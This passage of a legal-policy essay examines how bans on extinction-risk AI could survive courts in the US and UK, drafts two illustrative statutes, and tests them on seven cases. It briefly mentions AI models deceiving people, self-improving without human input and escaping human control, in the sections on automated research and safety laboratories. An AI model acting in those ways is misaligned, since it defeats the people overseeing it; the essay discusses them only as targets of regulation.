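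The midterm elections changed the outlook. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the new House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could veto a bill that left strong state laws in force, and the Democrats alone lack the two-thirds majorities needed to override him.

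State politicians are not very keen to regulate extinction risk themselves. The governors' association asked Congress on 22 November to preserve state authority over how people use AI, but it would leave national and international risks to Washington, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*. Keith (2026) reported a similar view from Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia opposed a three-year freeze on state rules ("Three years is a lifetime in AI") but thought the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Extinction is the clearest example of such a risk, so a state ban on AI that threatens extinction would have fewer defenders than a state law on deepfakes.

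### How much an agency may decide

An act can avoid vagueness by letting an agency fill in the details, but a legislature may hand over only so much lawmaking. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The test is lenient, and 1935 is the only year in which the Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes for failing it. The Court rejected another such challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025).

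*Touby v. United States* (1991) is the most useful precedent, because it involved a crime. Congress had let the attorney general ban new drugs temporarily, so that making one became an offence without a further vote in Congress. The Court upheld this because the attorney general first had to find an imminent hazard to public safety and consider several listed factors. The US superintelligence bill would let a new secretary adjust its threshold of 10²⁵ operations every year. To reduce the risk of being struck down, the act should list what the secretary must consider, such as improvements in algorithms and the results of capability tests.

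In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic importance. Halting the training of large AI models is certainly such a question, so the act should state explicitly that the agency may forbid training. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. If Congress wants the agency to define "superintelligence", the act must say so expressly.

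New York's courts can be stricter. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court annulled indoor smoking rules that a health agency had written after the legislature failed to agree on any. The agency had weighed health against business costs on its own and exempted some businesses, and the court thought that elected politicians should make those trade-offs. A 3356 directs officials to prevent the creation of AI systems that can cause substantial harm "without justification". It does not define what would justify the harm, so a rule against large training runs would be easy to challenge. A numerical limit in the act, which officials could adjust within a stated range, would be much safer.

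The test clause names no agency, but it has a related defect because it leaves the courts to decide who is guilty. The U.S. Supreme Court explained in *Dimaya* that the vagueness rule also protects the separation of powers, by barring a legislature from writing a law broad enough to cover everyone and leaving that decision to the courts.

### Legal certainty in Britain

The British equivalent of the vagueness rule is legal certainty. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), the House of Lords considered the cases of two men accused of public nuisance, an old offence that judges had developed without a statute. Anthony Rimmington had sent hundreds of racist letters and packages to individuals. Harry Goldstein had posted a little salt to a friend as a joke about the 2001 anthrax scare, and a sorting office was evacuated when some leaked out. Lord Bingham said that a law must be clear enough for people to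 know what it forbids before they act. The Lords found the offence clear enough when judges kept it to its traditional limits, but ruled for both men because their conduct fell outside them.

Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights has a similar effect. It prohibits punishment for something that was not a crime at the time, and the European Court of Human Rights has held that an offence must also be clearly defined. That requirement is fairly easy to meet when the defendant is in business. In *Cantoni v France* (1996), a supermarket manager complained that the legal definition of a medicine was too vague, and the court replied that people in business can be expected to take legal advice. The same reasoning would apply to an AI company with a large legal department, so clause 3 of ControlAI's draft would probably pass, even though it leaves "serious damage to the security of the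 United Kingdom" undefined. A volunteer programmer charged with "facilitating" would have a stronger argument that the offence was too vague.

Even a successful challenge would not remove the ban, because Parliament is sovereign and no court can strike down its Acts. But the Human Rights Act 1998 requires judges to read legislation compatibly with Convention rights as far as possible, which can change its effect a good deal. In *Sheldrake v DPP* (2004), a terrorism act required defendants to prove a defence, and the Lords read it as requiring them only to produce some evidence for it. A court could do the same to the draft's rule that employees must prove their innocence, and perhaps to its presumption about recklessness.

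If no compatible reading is possible, a higher court can make a declaration of incompatibility, which notifies Parliament of the problem but leaves the Act in force. In December 2004 the Law Lords made one about the detention of foreign terrorism suspects without trial, and the power to detain them lasted until Parliament replaced it the following March. An engineer convicted under the ban could therefore persuade the court that it is incompatible and still remain in prison.

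A court can quash ministers' regulations that go beyond the powers in the parent Act. If a minister acting under ControlAI's draft listed a skill that was not a reasonable sign of approaching superintelligence, a developer could have that entry removed. Parliament can delegate almost anything, but the rules it puts in the Act itself are much safer from the courts.

If Parliament enacted the test clause, British judges would have to give it some meaning. They would probably interpret it narrowly in favour of the accused, which would leave the ban in force but applicable to almost nobody.

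### Which changes answer which challenge

| Challenge | Change to the text | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Replace "threatens" with a stated risk from the defendant's own system, a number of deaths and a mental element | Whether jurors can judge the risk from a system nobody has run |
| Free speech | Forbid training above a limit, and exclude papers, teaching and source code | Whether publishing weights is speech |
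| Limits on one state's reach | Cover only training in the state and supply to people there | Whether the local benefit justifies the cost |
| Federal override | Pass a federal ban, or separate development from operation in a state one | What the next Congress enacts |
| Delegation | Put the first limit in the act, with factors and a range for changing it | How strictly a court will treat a power that creates crimes |
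| Legal certainty (UK) | Define the main terms in the Act, and apply the limit in force when training began | Whether clause 22 can keep its burden of proof |

The protection for papers and source code would let someone publish complete instructions for building a banned system, which others could then follow. An American drafter may have to accept this risk, because a court could strike down a wider ban on publication altogether.

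A 3356 also has a severability clause, meant to keep the rest in force if a court strikes down one part. That would let a judge remove "emotional harm" and keep the prohibition on autonomous weapons. Severability would not help the test clause, because that is a single sentence. A longer act should put the limit on training operations in its own section, so that the limit would still bind developers if a court struck down the offence based on danger.

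## A ban redrafted and tested on seven cases

A drafter can combine the repairs suggested so far into a short criminal ban or a longer act with a licensing agency. Both versions below are illustrations that no legislature has considered. Each is tested by whether it produces the result a sponsor wants. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders says the US Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act aims to ban "systems that humanity cannot fully control". Neither version goes that far, because that wording would cover even an ordinary chatbot, which nobody fully controls.

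### Version A: a narrow crime (illustration)

> 1. A person commits an offence by training, modifying, running or distributing an AI system in this country if the system is a banned system, or would be one if the person finished the work, and the person knows this or is aware of a substantial risk of it.
>
> 2. "Banned system" means an AI system, or a group of AI systems working together, that could, with or without a person's direction, cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. A court must assume that the system's safeguards have failed and that the system has the tools and computing power its developer could reasonably supply.
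>
> 3. "Human extinction" means that no living human being remains. A frozen embryo, a cell sample or a genetic record is not a living human being. "Permanent loss of human control" means that humanity as a whole can never regain control of its own affairs.
>
> 4. "AI system" means software, with any equipment it controls, that can adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify in advance. "Person" includes companies, universities, the government and the armed forces.
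>
> 5. A person who directs an AI system to do anything listed in section 1 is treated as doing it.
>
> 6. It is no defence that another person would have created the same danger, or that the person meant to produce benefits.
>
> 7. Teaching, publishing a research paper, and publishing source code without trained weights are not offences under this Act.
>
> 8. An individual is liable to up to 20 years in prison. An organisation is liable to a fine of up to one-tenth of its corporate group's worldwide turnover or of the money it has raised, whichever is greater. The court must order the destruction of every copy of the system that the offender controls.

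The departures from the test clause, with the reason for each:

- "No person shall" becomes "A person commits an offence if", because a bare prohibition leaves a court to work out whether breaking it is a crime.
- "Develop" becomes four acts that leave records, and the list also covers a thief who runs a copied model.
- "Artificial intelligence" becomes adaptive software, which excludes spreadsheets and engineered bacteria.
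- "Threatens" becomes "could", with stated assumptions, so that the court knows to judge the system without its safeguards.
- "The extinction of organic life" becomes human extinction or permanent loss of control, so surviving bacteria can't acquit anyone and a dead mosquito species can't convict anyone.
- The offence requires awareness of a substantial risk, which protects a careful team that was wrong.
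- The words "in this country" stop the clause from claiming to govern the whole world.
- Section 5 prevents a company from arguing that its AI built the banned system.
- Section 6 removes the two excuses that nearly every developer could offer.
- Section 7 keeps the ban away from speech that courts are likely to protect.
- Section 8 supplies the missing penalty, including one that a start-up without revenue would notice.

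### Version B: the same crime with an agency (illustration)

> Sections 1 to 8 are the same as in Version A.
>
> 9. No person may do any of the following in this country without a licence from the Agency: (a) train an AI model if training it and any earlier model whose weights it reuses takes more operations in total than the limit in force when that person's training began; (b) let AI systems choose the aims or methods of research on general-purpose AI, unless a person who understands each choice approves it first; (c) train, modify or distribute an AI system that substantially helps people to make a weapon able to kill a million people; (d) publish the weights of a model that needed a licence under paragraph (a).
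>
> 10. The limit is 10²⁴ floating-point operations. Changes to an existing model do not need a licence under section 9(a) if together they use fewer than 10²¹ operations.
>
> 11. An applicant must agree to test the system at stages the Agency sets, with its safeguards removed and after changes that a competent outsider could make. The Agency may license a dangerous model for study if the model stays in isolation and the licence sets a date for its destruction. It may not license a banned system.
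>
> 12. If the Agency reasonably suspects a breach of this Act, it may give a person written notice to stop training, modifying, running or distributing an AI system. The notice takes effect on receipt and lapses after 28 days unless a court extends it.
>
> 13. The Agency must review the limit at least every six months and publish its reasons. It may set the limit between 10²² and 10²⁵ operations, after considering progress in algorithms, the results of capability tests and the burden on lawful research. Only the legislature may set a limit outside that range.
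>
> 14. A person who breaches section 9 is liable to the fine in section 8 and, if they did so knowingly, to up to five years in prison. A person who knowingly disobeys a notice is liable to up to 14 years in prison.
>
> 15. The Agency, and people acting on its written instructions, may hold and run a suspected banned system for up to 30 days, to find out what it can do and to destroy it. Only a court may extend that period.

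Version B makes four further departures:

- Licences for precursors let the state act on evidence that exists before the dangerous system does.
- The duty to stop gives officials something to enforce on the day they become suspicious.
- The agency can move the limit as training gets cheaper, within a range that elected politicians chose.
- The inspectors' exemption means that the people who examine a seized model don't commit the offence themselves.

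### The seven cases

| Case | Test clause | Version A | Version B | Would a sponsor be satisfied? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training run, risk admitted | Depends on "threatens" | Only if the finished model would meet the definition | Yes, without a licence | With B |
| Biological design tool | Depends on the reading | Almost certainly not | Yes, if it substantially helps people make a mass-casualty weapon and has no licence | Mostly, with B |
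| AI-designed gene drive | Yes, if one species counts | No | No | Yes, with either |
| Autonomous military drone | No | No | No | Only if extinction is the sole concern |
| Automated AI research | Unclear | Only if it is leading to a banned system | Yes, without approval or a licence | With B, for now |
| Safety laboratory's dangerous model | Yes, if it is dangerous enough | Yes, if it meets the definition | Licence possible below the definition, none above it | Sponsors would disagree |
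| Open model that others modify | Unclear who "develops" it | Usually only the modifier | The publisher of a large model needs a licence | Not fully |

### A developer who admits the risk

The head of a company says publicly that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity, and the company then starts a training run of 10²⁶ operations. A sponsor would want this admission to count. Roll Call quoted Sanders as saying that if industry leaders "acknowledge they are losing control", it is irresponsible to let them carry on.

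The admission concerns AI in general, so it does little to prove that this particular training run threatens extinction, as the test clause requires. Under Version A, it is some evidence that the company was aware of the risk, but the prosecution must also prove what the finished model could do, and a conviction before training ends is very unlikely.

Under Version B, the prosecution needs only the server logs and proof that there was no licence. A silent company needs the same licence as a frank one. Roll Call reports that the US bill would similarly require firms to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. Casar defended these requirements by saying that leaving companies to act on their own risk tolerance "is not how this works in any other industry".

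Version B replaces the company's risk tolerance with the Agency's but sets no limit on the risk the Agency may accept. Officials who believed the 10% figure could still license the model if they did not think it would meet the definition of a banned system. To prevent this, a sponsor would have to write a maximum risk into section 11, which would raise the same dispute between experts that made a numerical cut-off unworkable in a criminal trial.

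### The biological design tool

Version A almost never applies to a tool that helps biologists design viruses. The prosecution would have to prove that a virus designed with it could kill every human, and no known virus comes close. The test clause might apply if the loss of any one species counts, since someone could presumably use the tool to design a virus that wipes out a rare frog species.

Real bills differ on whether a ban should cover only tools that work alone. ControlAI's draft doesn't cover a tool that an expert directs. The US bill's banned "precursor characteristics" include the ability to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Roll Call. A tool can do that without working alone. Version B follows the US bill.

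To prove substantial help, the prosecution would need an experiment. Testers could ask trained biologists to do a harmless task that resembles weapons work, and give only half of them the tool. If 12 of 20 people succeeded with the tool and 6 of 20 without it, a criminal court should still want a much bigger experiment, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

Many of these tools would fall below the training limit, because most are small. Evo 2, a DNA model released in 2025, took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations to train, just over the limit, but it is unusually large for its field.

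Casar said the US bill would "immediately halt" the capacity to develop biochemical weapons, according to Orlando Advocate. Version B is more lenient because it would license a tool that is as good at designing vaccines as it is at designing such weapons. Supporters of medical research would probably prefer that, but a sponsor who wants an outright halt would have to delete the licensing provision.

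### The gene drive

A laboratory uses AI to design a gene drive against a malaria mosquito. If the loss of one species breaches the test clause, the prosecution has to prove only that the design would probably eliminate the mosquito. Under Versions A and B, the prosecution would fail because it would have to connect the loss of that mosquito to the end of humanity and could not. Nearly any sponsor would be content with that outcome.

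The same rule would not cover a drive that spread by mistake to an insect that pollinates crops. A legislature could add the "destruction of the biosphere" definition to section 2, but the loss of one insect species would still fall far below its threshold. A 3356, the New York State Assembly bill, lets the secretary of state set special requirements for systems whose malfunction or misuse poses a high risk of "consequential or irreversible damage to the environment". This more flexible approach would suit the software better than a criminal ban.

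### The military drone

A drone that chooses its own targets can kill people unlawfully, but it can't end the species, so none of the three texts applies. A sponsor who also wants to ban autonomous weapons needs a separate offence. The offence in A 3356 is weaker than it looks, because the bill defines meaningful human control as the "ability" to manage, intervene in or override the weapon. One soldier with an off switch for 500 drones arguably has that ability, even if he can't watch them all.

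ControlAI's draft would not cover the drone as a precursor either. Its clause on high-risk technology concerns AI that can independently design, produce, modify or procure dangerous technology, such as vehicles "capable of causing physical harm". A drone normally does none of these things, but a purchasing program that orders delivery vans might.

A program with authority to launch nuclear missiles is a much harder case. It could be simple and still start a war that killed billions. Version A would probably not apply, because the prosecution would have to prove that nobody would survive. Version B's weapons licence covers help with making a weapon but not with firing one. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A short statute requiring human control would do more good than stretching either version to cover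 such a program.

### AI that automates AI research

According to Common Dreams, Casar told reporters that the US bill targets "recursive self-improvement", in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input. The test clause handles this badly because a harmless research system may eventually build a harmful model. Under Version A, the laboratory is responsible for what its agents build, but the prosecution must prove that the work was leading to a banned system and that the laboratory was aware of the risk. A laboratory that does not know what its agents will produce next therefore has a fair defence.

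Version B requires proof only that the agents chose the aims or methods of the research and that nobody who understood the choice approved it first. The prosecutor could learn from logs whether anyone approved the choice, and could question the approver about what the choice meant. Version B is also narrower than a ban on an ability. The US list of precursor characteristics includes a system's capacity to modify its own functions, which, read literally, could cover a phone app that installs its own updates.

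Once the agents became more capable than their supervisors, no employee could give a valid approval under Version B, so the laboratory would need a licence. The Agency's staff would probably understand the research even less than the supervisors did, and would honestly have to refuse every application, which amounts to a ban. A sponsor might welcome a ban, but should write it into the act instead of leaving it to officials.

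### The safety laboratory

Much research of this kind uses small models. A laboratory might train one to lie to see whether its tests can detect the lies. Such a model is far too weak to meet the definition in Version A, and it needs no licence under Version B. The US bill could be stricter, because the ability to deceive humans is one of the characteristics it bans.

A large and capable model is different. Under Version A, the prosecution must prove that the model meets the definition and that the laboratory was aware of the risk, and the research proposal would probably prove that awareness. The laboratory's good purpose is no defence. Version B allows a licence for a dangerous model kept in isolation, but never for a banned system. Careful wording can't close the gap this leaves, because the laboratory may be running the experiment to find out whether the model is a banned system. Testing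 at set stages helps, as long as the dangerous abilities appear gradually.

Sponsors would disagree about the right result. One who believes that no laboratory can contain a superintelligence should want the researchers to stop, however good their motives. Another might argue that without such experiments the Agency won't know what to look for. The public hearing that A 3356 requires for such projects is democratic, but it would also reveal the model's location to thieves.

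### The open model

If a company publishes a model's weights and a stranger removes the safeguards, trains the model further and connects it to new tools, the test clause doesn't settle which of them "developed" the result. Other bills deal with parts of the problem. S. 2938, a US Senate bill reproduced on congress.wiki, counts releasing an open-source system as deploying it. The draft Great American AI Act defines "material modification", according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. Such a definition can help a court decide when a changed model becomes somebody else's responsibility.

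Version A covers the stranger if the modified model meets the definition and he was aware of the risk. It covers the company only if the model already met the definition on release. Since the court must assume the safeguards have failed, the company can't blame the stranger for removing them. But the company is not responsible for abilities he added through further training. The 3 September wording from Sanders and Casar, which covered systems that were easy to modify, might have made the company responsible for those too.

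Under Version B, the publisher of a large model needs a licence and must test modified copies before publishing the model. The stranger may escape the licensing rules, because further training on ten million tokens takes only about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations for a model that uses 37 billion parameters at a time. That is roughly a 450th of the allowance for small changes. Lowering the allowance enough to cover him would require thousands of hobbyists to get licences for harmless work.

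No version can recall the copies. A 3356 calls a system "uncontained" when so many people have reproduced its code that controlling its use is practically impossible. It directs officials to prevent this but provides no remedy once it has happened. Neither does Version B, whose notices bind only the people who receive them.

### Ten questions for any such bill

Official drafting guidance helps more with a ban's wording than with its substance. Britain's Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts government bills, discourages "shall". The Office of the Legislative Counsel in the US House of Representatives distinguishes "means", which makes a definition complete, from "includes", which leaves it open. The second and seventh questions draw on that advice.

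1. What fact must the prosecution prove, and will the evidence exist before the harm occurs?
2. Does each important definition use "means"? A 3356's list of high-risk systems begins "shall, at least, include", which leaves it open.
3. Would one survivor, or one extinct species, change the verdict?
4. Must the court judge the system with its safeguards working or after they have failed?
5. Which of these could be guilty: the engineer, the director, the investor, the website that hosts the code, the volunteer and the government?
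6. What must the accused have known, and can a company avoid guilt by ordering no tests?
7. Does every prohibition state its penalty, and does every cross-reference lead to the right clause?
8. Who can order the work to stop today, and how soon must a court review the order?
9. If training becomes ten times cheaper next year, who changes the limit, and how far may they move it?
10. Which systems already in use would be illegal on the day the act takes effect? If the sponsor can't answer, the bill isn't ready for a vote.
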